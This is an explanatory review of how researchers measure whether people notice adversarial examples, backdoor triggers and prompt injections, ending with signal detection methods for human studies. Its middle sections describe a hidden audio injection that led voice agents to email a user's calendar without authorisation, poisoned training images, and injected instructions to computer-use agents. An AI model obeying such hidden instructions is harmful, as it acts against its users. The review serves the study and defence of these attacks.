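# Measuring whether people notice attacks on machine-learning systems

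## Attacks that people are not supposed to notice

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made or altered to make a machine-learning model fail. The model might name the object in a photograph, turn speech into text, or read web pages and act on a user's behalf. The attacker usually starts with an ordinary input and makes a small change, called a perturbation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make an image classifier fail, and a large literature grew from that result.

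Their phrase contains a claim about a program and a claim about people. Anyone can check the first by running the classifier, but checking the second requires showing people the pictures, which few researchers did for much of the field's history. Researchers nonetheless freely describe changes as imperceptible, inaudible, stealthy or natural-looking. These words all concern covertness, or escaping human notice. Covertness has several senses, which need separate tests.

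### A photograph and a recording

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every colour value in the photograph by the same tiny amount, up or down, whichever increased the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. The classifier then labelled the panda a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) records. Goodfellow and colleagues called the change "imperceptibly small" and gave its size as .007 on the model's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a smaller change would be lost when the file was saved. This argument is about storage, though for a change this small it is probably also a good guide to what people can see. It becomes a worse guide as the changes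 grow.

Such a small change can matter because its effects add up. The simplest case is a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. The attack shifts this sum by ε × m × n, where ε is the amount each value changes, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour image 299 pixels square has 268,203 values. If each value changes by .007 and the average weight is .01, the sum shifts by about 19.

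Goodfellow and colleagues used far larger steps on handwritten digits, .25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They defended these steps by arguing that people can still read the digits, so the standard had weakened within one paper from changes people can't see to changes that leave the digits readable.

The best-known early example for sound comes from Carlini and Wagner (2018). In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, they altered recordings to make DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, transcribe them as phrases the attacker chose. They tried ten wrong phrases for each of 100 recordings and counted an attempt as a success only if the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly. Every attempt succeeded, so the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants, was 100%.

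The sound that Carlini and Wagner added to the recordings peaked on average 31 decibels below the speech, at about 3% of the speech's peak amplitude. They compared this gap to the one between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval was wide, from −45 decibels (about 0.6% of the peak) to −15 (about 18%). Carlini and Wagner wrote that a small enough perturbation "will be imperceptible to humans", which is true by definition, and encouraged readers to listen for themselves.

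### Hidden triggers and hidden instructions

An attacker can also tamper with a model while others are building it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to give a chosen answer whenever a particular trigger appears, often by slipping doctored examples into the training data. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that reads a stop sign as "go straight" when the sign has a yellow sticker on it. The observer, the person who might notice the attack, may be an auditor who checks the training images by hand, long before any driver meets the sign. The auditor and the driver can see different things. In one backdoor design that Liu and colleagues tested, the poisoned training images have correct labels and no visible trigger, and the trigger appears only when the attacker uses it.

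Assistants built on large language models can be attacked in another way, called prompt injection, because they can mistake the material they work on for instructions. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides prompt injection by who is attacking. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and controls the whole input, typically to attempt a jailbreak, which means getting around the model's safety training. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the assistant will read or hear, such as a web page, a meeting recording or a piece of music.

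Chen and colleagues' own attack is indirect and uses audio. On user requests not used to prepare it, the attack had average success rates of 79% to 96% across 13 audio models, depending on the misbehaviour. It also got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to take actions their users had not authorised. Because the user may be listening while the audio plays, Chen and colleagues shaped the perturbation to resemble room echo, and they call the result highly imperceptible.

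The researchers support that description with computed measures. They report a signal-to-noise ratio above 28.6 decibels, along with scores for spectral distortion, speech quality and intelligibility, and state that the experiments involved no human subjects. They compared the attack with a copy of the recording to which they had already added an echo. The figures therefore show how closely the attack resembles the echoing copy, but not how a listener would perceive the echo.

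### How "unnoticed" became "small"

Much of the work on images writes the attacker's problem in one form, which Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, set out like this:

maximise ℓ(x, y, θ) subject to d(x, x0) ≤ ε

Here x0 is the original image, x the altered one, y the correct label and θ the trained model. The loss ℓ rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker makes ℓ as large as possible while keeping the distance d between the two images within a limit ε. A variant looks for the smallest distance that still produces a wrong answer.

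The distance is usually a pixel norm. Take a grey image of four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, and change the first pixel by +3 and the third by −4. The 0-norm counts the pixels that changed, which gives 2. The 1-norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 4 = 7. The 2-norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. The infinity-norm is the largest single change, 4. (For any p from 1 upwards, the p-norm raises each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root; the infinity-norm is the limit as p grows.) Two other changes to the same image give a different picture:

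| Change to the four pixels | 0-norm | 1-norm | 2-norm | Infinity-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 9, 0) | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The single altered pixel in the last row is the smallest of the three changes by the 0-norm and the largest by the 2-norm and the infinity-norm. It cannot be both the hardest and the easiest to see, so these norms cannot all match how visible a change is to people. None of them depends on where the altered pixels are, so a speck in an empty sky counts the same as a speck in the panda's eye.

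A common budget is an infinity-norm of 8 out of 255, which lets every colour value in the image change by up to 8 at once. Human perception enters the formula only through the choice of d and ε, when researchers assume that the allowed changes are the ones nobody would notice. Sen and colleagues identify this as the assumption behind the formulation, and some papers state it outright. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which proposed training models against such attacks, chose its allowed set so that it "captures perceptual similarity between images". It then used the infinity-norm and left fuller notions of similarity to later research. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) relied on earlier work for the view that such norms are "reasonable approximations of human perceptual distance", but granted that no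 norm measures it perfectly.

Papers still routinely equate changes people cannot see with changes that have a small norm. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with pairs of pictures that look identical to the human eye and restates this, "mathematically speaking", as a very small norm. This does little harm in a theory paper, since a theorem about norms holds whatever people see. It matters more when the conclusion concerns security.

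The set of allowed changes can be too broad or too narrow. If it includes changes that people notice, engineers spend effort on attacks that a person would have caught. If it leaves out changes that people don't notice, the defence does not cover those attacks and human inspectors miss them too. Sen and colleagues found cases of both in an experiment on the thresholds at which people start to notice changes.

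### When it matters that someone notices

A person who notices an attack can often stop it. A user who hears a strange command can cancel it, and an auditor who spots a doctored training image can delete it before the model learns from it. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that when a person can intervene between the model's output and the final decision, an attack that fools the model must still get past the person to succeed. The person can stop an attack without noticing anything wrong with the input. A driver may never see what is wrong with a road sign but still take the wheel when the car does something odd.

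The audio attack by Chen and colleagues suggests how much a human check can help. In one test, the hidden instruction was to read the user's calendar and email its contents. Two models did this in 95% and 83% of trials. The third, Voxtral-Mini, did it in 59% of trials, and often stopped to ask the user for confirmation before sending.

How closely people look also depends on the setting. Fan and colleagues expect users to accept suggestions about films or email with little scrutiny, so an attacker could use a cruder perturbation there, and to examine a loan approval more carefully. They suggest that people under severe time pressure may skip the check even when the stakes are high. They infer this from research on trust in AI, and their own experiments are simulations, so it is more a reasonable hypothesis about attacks than a finding.

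Other attacks gain little or nothing from going unnoticed. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot has nobody to hide from, because they are the only person in the conversation. In malware detection, as Carlini and Wagner described it in 2016, the attacker wins if a slightly modified malicious file still works and the classifier passes it as harmless, regardless of how the file looks to a person. An agent that fetches audio from web pages by itself may process a hidden instruction that no one plays aloud.

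*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued from considerations like these that anyone who cites security as a reason to study a particular set of rules for attackers should describe at least one realistic situation in which those rules apply. If the rule is that changes must be too small to notice, the situation has to include someone who would see or hear the input and could do something about it.

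### How seldom anyone checked

Sen and colleagues looked at how authors justified the assumption. Of 32 recent papers they surveyed, 27 used pixel norms as the distance, and each of those had more than 100 citations. In a fifth of the 27, the authors assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception. In half, they used the norms because other papers did, and in the rest they gave no justification.

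*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) was an early exception. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues turned some pixels in images of handwritten digits to full brightness, on average 32 of the 784, and got a classifier to report the digit they wanted 97.1% of the time. They then asked 349 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. The workers recognised unaltered images as digits in 97.4% of cases and named the digit correctly in 95.3%. When fewer than 112 pixels (14.29%) were changed, the figures were 95% and 90%. Above that threshold, correct naming fell to 71%.

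Papernot and colleagues concluded from this that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation", but the two questions could not show that because they measured only recognition. A worker might see thirty white specks scattered around a 7, think the picture strange, and still answer that it was a digit and that the digit was 7. The study is quite good evidence that the altered digits stayed readable, since it has a baseline from unaltered images. Readability was most of what the researchers wanted, because they had defined the attacker's goal as an image that people still classify correctly.

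Larger tests with people came later. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers rarely evaluated their claims of stealth. They rebuilt 20 published attacks, collected more than 1,500 questionnaire responses, and found that most of the attacks made changes people could see. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) reviewed attacks that have no pixel budget and, for instance, recolour parts of a scene. No norm could guarantee, even in principle, that people would not notice such changes, yet many of the papers did not evaluate image quality and others relied only on automated scores. Fazlija and colleagues tested six of these attacks with 346 participants and found that none produced imperceptible images.

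Keeping an attack within a perturbation budget did not guarantee that people would miss it either. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, surveyed 127 people about images attacked with an infinity-norm budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two of the attacks, more than half the respondents called the images "very much visible".

Fan and colleagues found that only nine of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 engaged meaningfully with human topics. Their filter compared abstracts with descriptions of themes such as perception and trust, so it would miss a small user study in an appendix, and the figure is not a count of papers that tested people. Computed scores remain a common way to argue that an attack is stealthy. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine such scores, for the sensible reason that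 individual scores can disagree and attackers can optimise against any one of them. Even if all nine agreed, researchers would still need to compare them with human judgements to learn much about whether people notice the attack.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a small study in its appendix. Ten participants each viewed 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with the same pixel budget (ε = 16). The researchers told them that exactly half of the images were perturbed, although all were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. Because everyone had to pick half, the selection rates average 50% regardless of what people saw, and only the differences between attacks are informative. Participants picked images from one attack 84% of the time, from another 54%, and from the remaining two about 30%. Because ε was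 the same for all four attacks, it cannot explain these differences in visibility.

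## What it can mean for an attack to go unnoticed

People can miss an attack because they see no change at all. They can also see the change and think nothing of it. Covertness covers both cases and several others, which come down to at least five properties:

| Property | When it holds | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishability | The observer cannot tell the altered item from the reference, which is the unaltered original | Are these two images identical? |
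| Naturalness | The item looks or sounds ordinary on its own | Does this look like a real, unedited photograph? |
| Unintelligibility | The observer notices something but does not understand the hidden content | What words did you hear? |
| Unchanged reading | The observer gives the altered item the same label or meaning as the original | What does this picture show? |
| Non-recognition | The observer does not realise that the item is an attack | Do you think someone is trying to deceive you or the system? |

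An attack that everyone can tell from the original can still have any of the five properties except indistinguishability.

### No visible difference

A test of indistinguishability needs an original, an altered copy and a question about whether they differ. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) ran a fairly clean test of this kind in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*. They altered each of 80 photographs in two ways, once with changes spread over the whole image and once with changes only in visually busy regions, where they expected people to miss them. Thirty-five participants saw each pair of images for five seconds and then pressed "Identical" or "Different". A third of the 240 pairs showed an original next to itself. Participants almost always called those pairs identical, so when they pressed "Different" for an altered image, they had probably seen a difference.

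Participants pressed "Identical" more than half the time for the attack in busy regions, and far more often than for the other attack. But they pressed it significantly less often than for pairs that really were identical, so some of the changes must have been visible. Göpfert and colleagues' statistics therefore don't support their conclusion that people do not perceive these images as different from the originals.

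The result of such a test also depends on its conditions. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* points out that whether people can tell two images apart depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences. Sometimes there is no original to compare with, as when a spammer composes an advertising image from scratch to get it past a filter.

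Indistinguishability does not guarantee the other properties either. A perfect copy of a strange-looking original will also look strange. For example, Liu and colleagues tested a dataset in *Hide and Seek* that places handwritten digits over patches of colour photographs. Participants who were given no sample images called 48.8% of the unaltered pictures suspicious. An observer may also suspect an attack just because the model behaves oddly.

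### Visible changes that people accept

Some attackers add something visible that fits the scene. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) describes a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary object, such as a harness. Comparing a doctored image with its original would be pointless, since only the doctored one contains the harness. The researchers instead mixed ten doctored images with ten ordinary photographs that already contained a harness, and asked 40 participants to tell which were which. This tests whether the doctored images look natural, which is a sensible thing to measure when an auditor never sees the originals.

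Fazlija and colleagues build naturalness into their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, one with no limit on how far the pixels may change. People must still give the altered image its original label, the model must get it wrong, and the image must meet a condition that they call Δ-imperceptibility:

|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

R is a person's rating of how modified an image seems, x′ is an altered image, x is an image from the set that the originals came from, and E is the average. The condition holds if altered images seem, on average, as real as unaltered ones, within a tolerance Δ. People don't have to compare an altered image with its own original. An altered image can also pass despite having flaws, if they are common in the source collection. For example, many older images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have low resolution and odd lighting.

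One of the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested shows how different seeming real is from being indistinguishable from the original. It generates new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. On a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), participants gave these pictures an average of −1.16. They rated pictures from an attack that keeps the scene but recolours it as less real, at −1.69 on average, though both attacks failed the test.

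Hidden voice commands are an example of an unintelligible attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* discusses earlier work on these commands, which are noises that a voice assistant interprets as instructions but that people cannot understand. People in the room can hear the noise, but the paper argues that whether it makes them suspicious depends on where the device is used. For example, a burst of static that people ignore in a noisy kitchen might alarm someone in a quiet bedroom.

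Often the attacker only needs people to understand the altered content as they would the original. The same paper describes pirates who stream pay-per-view boxing matches and want to evade software that looks for copyrighted video. They crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers can see the change but don't mind, because they can still watch the fight. They also want the pirates to succeed, so the pirates have no reason to hide the change from them.

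A single study can also get different results for whether people recognize an object and whether they think it looks natural. *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021) reports tests of camouflage patterns painted on a simulated car to fool vision models. The researchers asked 106 participants to assign each pattern to one of eight options: the correct class, six similar classes and "I cannot tell what it is". For the researchers' own pattern, 49.6% chose correctly. In a separate task, participants scored how natural the patterns looked, and 60.4% judged that pattern natural. Neither figure can replace the other, and neither measures whether people noticed the car's unusual paint job, though they presumably did.

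Whether people recognize an attack depends on what they take the change to be. Stickers or scratches on a stop sign are easy to see, but a passer-by will probably blame vandals. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* adds that an attacker could knock the sign over, which also happens in high winds. In another of its scenarios, a banned visitor tries to get past a face-recognition camera while guards watch the entrance. The guards don't know the face of everyone who is banned, so the visitor needs a disguise that looks like a real person's uncovered face. The disguise doesn't have to resemble the visitor's own face.

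In 2018, the paper found no compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would need indistinguishability. A less noticeable change could still help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery or making the attack easier to deny. But an attacker who could not make an invisible change could often use a visible one or start from a different input.

### Three kinds of observer

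Liu and colleagues designed *Hide and Seek* around an auditor who inspects images by hand, and varied what the auditor could compare them with. They ran 20 attacks, ten of which were backdoors and ten of which altered the input to a trained model, on six image collections: ImageNet photographs, tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, German traffic signs, and three sets of digits. When an input attack needed a limit on how much each pixel could change, the default was 8 out of 255.

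They defined three types of defender. An informed defender has the original of every suspect image, as the owner of a dataset might when checking it for tampering. A knowledgeable defender has unaltered samples from the same dataset, but not the originals of the suspect images. A referenceless defender has nothing to compare the suspect images with, like a novice who downloads a ready-made model from the internet.

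Each observer had a separate questionnaire with 20 items. Participants in the informed role saw pairs of images and answered whether the two looked identical. The images were identical in a tenth of the pairs. Participants in the knowledgeable role saw three unaltered samples, then marked each of 20 single images from the same dataset as benign or suspicious. The referenceless questionnaire was the same but without the three unaltered samples.

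Liu and colleagues sent the questionnaires to senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions, after a trial with online workers had produced almost random answers. They chose these students to resemble system administrators and people who use machine learning at work. Over six weeks they collected 1,526 responses with 30,369 annotations, each a judgement on one image or pair. The detection rate is the share of altered images that participants called different or suspicious, also known as the hit rate:

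| | Original beside the suspect image | Samples from the same dataset | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 504 | 512 | 510 |
| Annotations | 9,991 | 10,209 | 10,169 |
| Mean detection rate | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Slight warping of the image | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| Square patch | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Participants could usually detect most of the attacks when they saw them beside the original. They detected 17 of the attacks more than 70% of the time, and took a median of 91 seconds for all 20 pairs, or less than five seconds a pair.

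When participants could not see the originals, the mean detection rate fell by almost 14 percentage points. It then rose by about six points when participants had no sample images either, contrary to the researchers' expectation that this group would do worst. But participants without samples also flagged more of the unaltered images, so they may have been more suspicious rather than better at spotting alterations.

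The reference mattered much more for some attacks than for others. Participants caught the square patch about 99% of the time, whatever they had to compare it with, because a bright square in a photograph looks wrong on its own. For attacks that transform the whole picture, such as warping or recolouring it, the mean detection rate fell from 72.9% when participants saw the original alongside to around 50% when they didn't.

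### Which figure is the stealth of the attack?

One of those whole-picture attacks imitates Instagram's Nashville filter. The attacker trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever an image has the filter's tint. When participants saw the original alongside the filtered image, they detected the attack 98.6% of the time, one of the highest rates in the study. In the two questionnaires that didn't show the original, they detected it only 33% to 39% of the time, which was among the lower rates.

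An attack's stealth depends on the observer, so the relevant figure depends on the threat model, which describes who is attacking, what they can do and who might stop them. If someone might tamper with a company's own dataset and the company has kept clean copies, its auditors are in the informed role and the filter hardly hides anything. A team that downloads its training images from strangers has no originals, so the lower range is the better guide. Averaging the two figures would give about 67%, which describes neither situation.

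The 98.6% figure may also matter little in practice, because an auditor who has the originals can have a computer compare the files and find even changes nobody can see. Some differences would not come from an attack, since saving an image again can alter it slightly, but the auditor would at least know where to look. Whether people can see a change matters more when the original is missing.

The fall from 98.6% to between 33% and 39% also has two causes that the design cannot separate. Liu and colleagues removed the original image and changed the question from whether two images look identical to whether one image looks benign or suspicious. A participant could notice the tint, recognise a photo filter and reasonably mark the picture as benign. The lower figures therefore reflect both how natural the images looked and whether participants noticed the filter, so they do not show that about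 two-thirds failed to see it. Asking another group whether each single image looked edited, without mentioning attacks, would help to separate the two. The researchers describe stealth as "invisibility" for the informed defender and "visual benignness" for the other two. This difference probably also helps to explain why computed distances from the original predicted detection much better when participants could see that original.

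Some threat models include no observer. *VPI-Bench* (2025) places malicious instructions in emails, messages and pop-ups to test agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. It assumes that users hand over a task and stop watching, but acknowledges that real users may see the instructions and intervene. Its results therefore show how often agents obey such instructions when nobody is watching. Measuring how often the attacks would succeed in front of a user would require a study that includes users.

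### What the observer knows

People shown the same images can still differ in what they expect. Panebianco et al. asked survey participants beforehand whether they knew what an adversarial example was. Those who didn't were more "paranoid" in their ratings, but both groups ranked the attacks by visibility in the same order. This suggests that a ranking of attacks may carry over from experts to the public more reliably than any single rate.

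Instructions also affect what people notice. In another study reported in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, participants knew they were looking for perturbations. They labelled 50 single images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images when the pixel budget was 16 out of 255 and 27.4% when it was 8. People using an assistant who hadn't been warned would probably flag fewer. The test is therefore demanding for the attack, unless the threat model includes someone with access to the originals.

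### What common study questions measure

Many researchers ask participants which of two images looks more realistic. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used this question in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* to test an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. Participants saw an original and its altered version side by side for two seconds, then chose the more "visually realistic" one. The 93 participants gave 2,740 answers and chose the altered image 47.01% of the time. Xiao and colleagues noted that perfectly realistic images would be chosen 50% of the time, and concluded that theirs were "almost indistinguishable from natural images".

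When participants are asked which of two images looks more natural, a score of 50% does not show that they saw no difference. Suppose an attack slightly bends the frame of a bicycle, and every participant sees that the two bicycles differ. If both look plausible, participants have no reason to prefer either and will split about evenly, just as they would if nobody had seen a difference. An altered image could even score above 50% if it looked smoother or sharper than the original. The score measures how natural the altered image looks compared with the original, and the bicycle attack does well on that measure.

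Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) later asked a different question about the same pixel-moving attack. In *SSTA*, they showed participants a clean image with other versions to its right and asked whether those versions were the same as the clean one. Participants picked out the attack in more than 90% of annotations. The researchers add that people could still identify the objects correctly despite the noticeable changes.

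The difference in the questions asked does not explain the whole gap between 47% and 90%. The later study had only slightly more than 20 participants, who could zoom in and had up to 100 seconds per image instead of two. The researchers were also promoting a rival attack and made their own versions of the older one, perhaps with stronger distortion. The two results are still compatible, because people can easily tell two images apart without knowing which is more realistic.

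Another common method is to show people one image at a time and ask whether it looks natural. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, used it to test an attack that disguises large changes as ordinary textures, such as stains on a road sign. They compared this attack with a conspicuous patch and with pixel noise of up to 16 out of 255. They showed 130 participants the altered images in random order and collected 1,953 choices between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic". Participants chose "natural and realistic" for 19.0% of the patch images, 77.3% of the noise images and 80.7% of the camouflage images.

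Duan and colleagues concluded that their camouflage was as stealthy as the noise, even though its changes could be of any size. That is a fair reading for naturalness, but they give no rate for clean images, and all three kinds of image they describe showing were altered. The study therefore ranks the three attacks without showing how close the best one came to an unaltered photograph. If people would call 95% of clean photographs natural, the camouflage's 81% is 14 points short. But some ordinary photographs look odd, and if people would call only 81% of clean ones natural, the camouflage has almost no room to improve.

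The wording of the question may matter as much as the images. Participants in the camouflage study rejected about 23% of the noise images as unnatural. In *Hide and Seek*, participants who had sample images flagged the noise-based attacks on finished models 49.4% of the time, although the usual budget was half as large. The studies used different pictures and participants, and many of the pictures in *Hide and Seek* were tiny, which may explain some of the gap. But people asked whether an image is "suspicious" may also flag slight grain that people judging realism would accept.

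Some researchers ask participants to find the attack. *IAP* (2025) describes a test of a nearly invisible patch. In it, 28 people with a background in machine learning saw pairs of clean and altered images and could answer that the left image looked adversarial, the right one did, both did or both looked clean. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an older kind of patch. This is good evidence of non-recognition, especially with such experienced participants. It is weaker evidence of indistinguishability, because someone who noticed a faint difference but thought it harmless would have answered "both clean". A fifth option, "they differ, but neither looks adversarial", would have identified those cases.

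*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tests whether people can spot doctored images without the originals, as some auditors would have to. The researchers told twenty participants what backdoor triggers usually look like, then asked them to find the one doctored image in each group of five. The other four were clean pictures, and none was the doctored image's original. Participants did no better than guessing, which misses the doctored image 80% of the time. The doctored images therefore did not stand out even to people who knew what to look for, though an auditor with the originals might still have seen the change.

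## Telling sensitivity from readiness to say "altered"

In *Hide and Seek*, participants who had no sample images caught more attacks than those who had them. They may have been better at spotting attacks, or they may have been more willing to suspect any picture. Psychologists have used signal detection theory to separate these explanations since the 1950s. It gives one number for sensitivity, which is how well an observer distinguishes altered items from unaltered ones, and another for response bias, which is the observer's readiness to say "altered" regardless of what is shown.

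### Evidence and a criterion

Suppose an auditor looks at images one at a time and calls each "altered" or "unaltered". Signal detection theory treats the auditor's impression of an image as a single number, the strength of the evidence that someone has tampered with it. Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory* that this number varies from trial to trial, partly because scenes differ and partly because the nervous system responds differently to the same scene. Altered images give stronger evidence on average, but the two ranges overlap, so a badly compressed photograph may look more suspicious than a careful attack. The auditor therefore needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and says "altered" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

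Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example that applies well to the auditor. The evidence follows two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for unaltered items and 2 for altered items. With the criterion at 0.5, 93.3% of altered items exceed it (the hit rate), as do 30.9% of unaltered items (the false-alarm rate). If the auditor becomes more cautious and moves the criterion to 1.5, the hit rate falls to 69.1% and the false-alarm rate to 6.7%. Anyone who looked only at the hit rate would think the auditor had become worse at telling altered items from unaltered ones, although neither curve has moved.

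Two formulas recover the positions of the curves and the criterion from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and it is zero when the observer cannot tell altered items from unaltered ones. The bias measure c is the distance from the criterion to the midpoint between the curves, and it is negative when the observer leans towards "altered" and positive when the observer leans towards "unaltered". For the auditor, d′ is 2 with either criterion, while c moves from −0.5 to +0.5.

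Comparing c across papers requires checking how each one defines it. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, and Landy measures c from the centre of the unaltered curve instead of the midpoint between the two curves.

The percentage of correct answers also mixes sensitivity with bias. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a memory test. Participant A recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier but also accepts 16% of the new ones, and gets 84% of the answers right. Participant B accepts 98% of the old faces and half of the new ones, and gets 74% right. Both have a d′ of 2, so B's lower score reflects bias rather than a worse memory.

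Observers set their criterion partly by how common they think attacks are and how serious each kind of mistake is. Landy derives the best setting from these two factors. For an auditor with a d′ of 1.5 who knows that one image in 100 is altered and wants only to maximize correct answers, the best criterion lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the midpoint. At that setting, the auditor catches only about 1% of the attacks. If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion returns to the midpoint and the hit rate rises to 77%. Real people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. A hit rate from a study in which most images are altered is therefore a poor predictor of the hit rate in an audit in which almost none are. The d′ from that study is more likely to carry over.

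Someone who often says "altered" may be reporting less cautiously, or may be perceiving a stronger signal, so that even clean images look odd to them. The value of c does not show which explanation is right, and *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* points out that the two are hard to tell apart in a yes/no task.

### The main tasks

The auditor's job is a yes/no task: judging one item at a time, when some are altered and some are not. An observer who sees no difference has equal hit and false-alarm rates. If half the items are altered, this observer gets 50% of the answers right. With any other mix, the score depends on how often the observer says "altered".

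In two-alternative forced choice, the observer gets an altered and an unaltered item, side by side or in succession, and must say which one is altered. Guessing gives 50%. The general readiness to say "altered" drops out, because exactly one item is altered and the observer only has to pick the one with the stronger evidence. The difference between the two impressions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, since each impression adds its own variation. That gives the formula

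d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

so 76% correct corresponds to a d′ of 1. Observers can still favour the left image or the later sound. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* notes that a series of studies have found biases even in this design. Researchers can limit the damage by randomising the positions and checking the scores for each position separately. They also need a question with a right answer, and "Which image looks more realistic?" may not have one.

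In a same/different task, the observer says whether two items match. Participants understand this easily and need no description of the alteration. But the task reintroduces bias, because each observer decides how large a difference must be to answer "different". Guessing can also produce high scores. In the side-by-side questionnaire of *Hide and Seek*, nine in ten pairs contained an altered image, so a participant who always answered "different" would have been right 90% of the time.

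The sensitivity implied by a same/different result also depends on how observers decide. One rule is to sort each item into a category and check whether the categories match. Another, the distance rule, is to say "different" when the two items seem further apart than some limit. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2021) compared eight such rules in *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination*. They showed 54 students pairs of moving-dot displays and asked how sure they were that the directions were the same or different. A version of the distance rule with separate limits for the two directions of change best explained the students' answers.

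The choice of rule can change d′ considerably. *Computing discriminability (A', d') and bias with R* (Pallier, 2002) provides code for the standard textbook formulas. In the side-by-side questionnaire, participants answered "different" for 75.9% of the altered pairs and 5.23% of the identical pairs. These rates give a d′ of about 3.0 under the category rule and about 3.7 under the distance rule. The yes/no formula, which is wrong for this design, would give 2.3. The first two figures are also rough, because their formulas assume that either item can come first, and in this questionnaire the original always did.

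An ABX task presents items A and B, then a third item, X, which is a copy of one of them. The observer says which one X matches, and guessing is right 50% of the time. Observers also don't need a criterion for "altered" or to know what kind of change to look for. But they have to compare three impressions, which makes the task harder than forced choice. *Perceptual discrimination difficulty and familiarity in the Uncanny Valley* reports an experiment on faces in which, to balance the order, each pair appeared four times, once for each combination of which face came first and which was X.

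The same percentage therefore reflects different sensitivities in different tasks. The figures below, calculated from the standard formulas, assume unbiased observers and equal numbers of each kind of trial. The ranges cover different decision rules.

| Task | Correct answers from guessing | Correct answers when d′ = 1 | d′ if 75% of answers are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-alternative forced choice | 50% | 76% | 0.95 |
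| Yes/no | 50% | 69% | 1.35 |
| ABX | 50% | 58–60% | 1.79–2.02 |
| Same/different | 50% | 56–57% | 2.10–2.55 |

Observers could score 76% on an image attack in forced choice and 59% on a sound attack in ABX and still be equally sensitive to both, even though the sound attack would look much better hidden. Converting the scores to d′ first makes the comparison fairer. Huang and colleagues cite studies of taste, vowels, line length and pitch in which different tasks gave matching values of d′.

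### How large a change people notice

An attacker or an auditor often wants to know how large a change can be before people notice it. Researchers can vary the size of the change and plot performance against it. The resulting curve, called a psychometric function, is usually S-shaped. In forced choice it starts near 50% for tiny changes, climbs, and flattens out near 100%. In a yes/no task it starts at the false-alarm rate.

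Landy describes an efficient yes/no design with six signal strengths. Half the trials contain no signal, and the other half are divided equally among the six strengths, in random order. All six share one false-alarm rate, so a d′ can be calculated for each without separate no-signal trials. A study of perturbations could do the same with six pixel budgets and one set of clean images.

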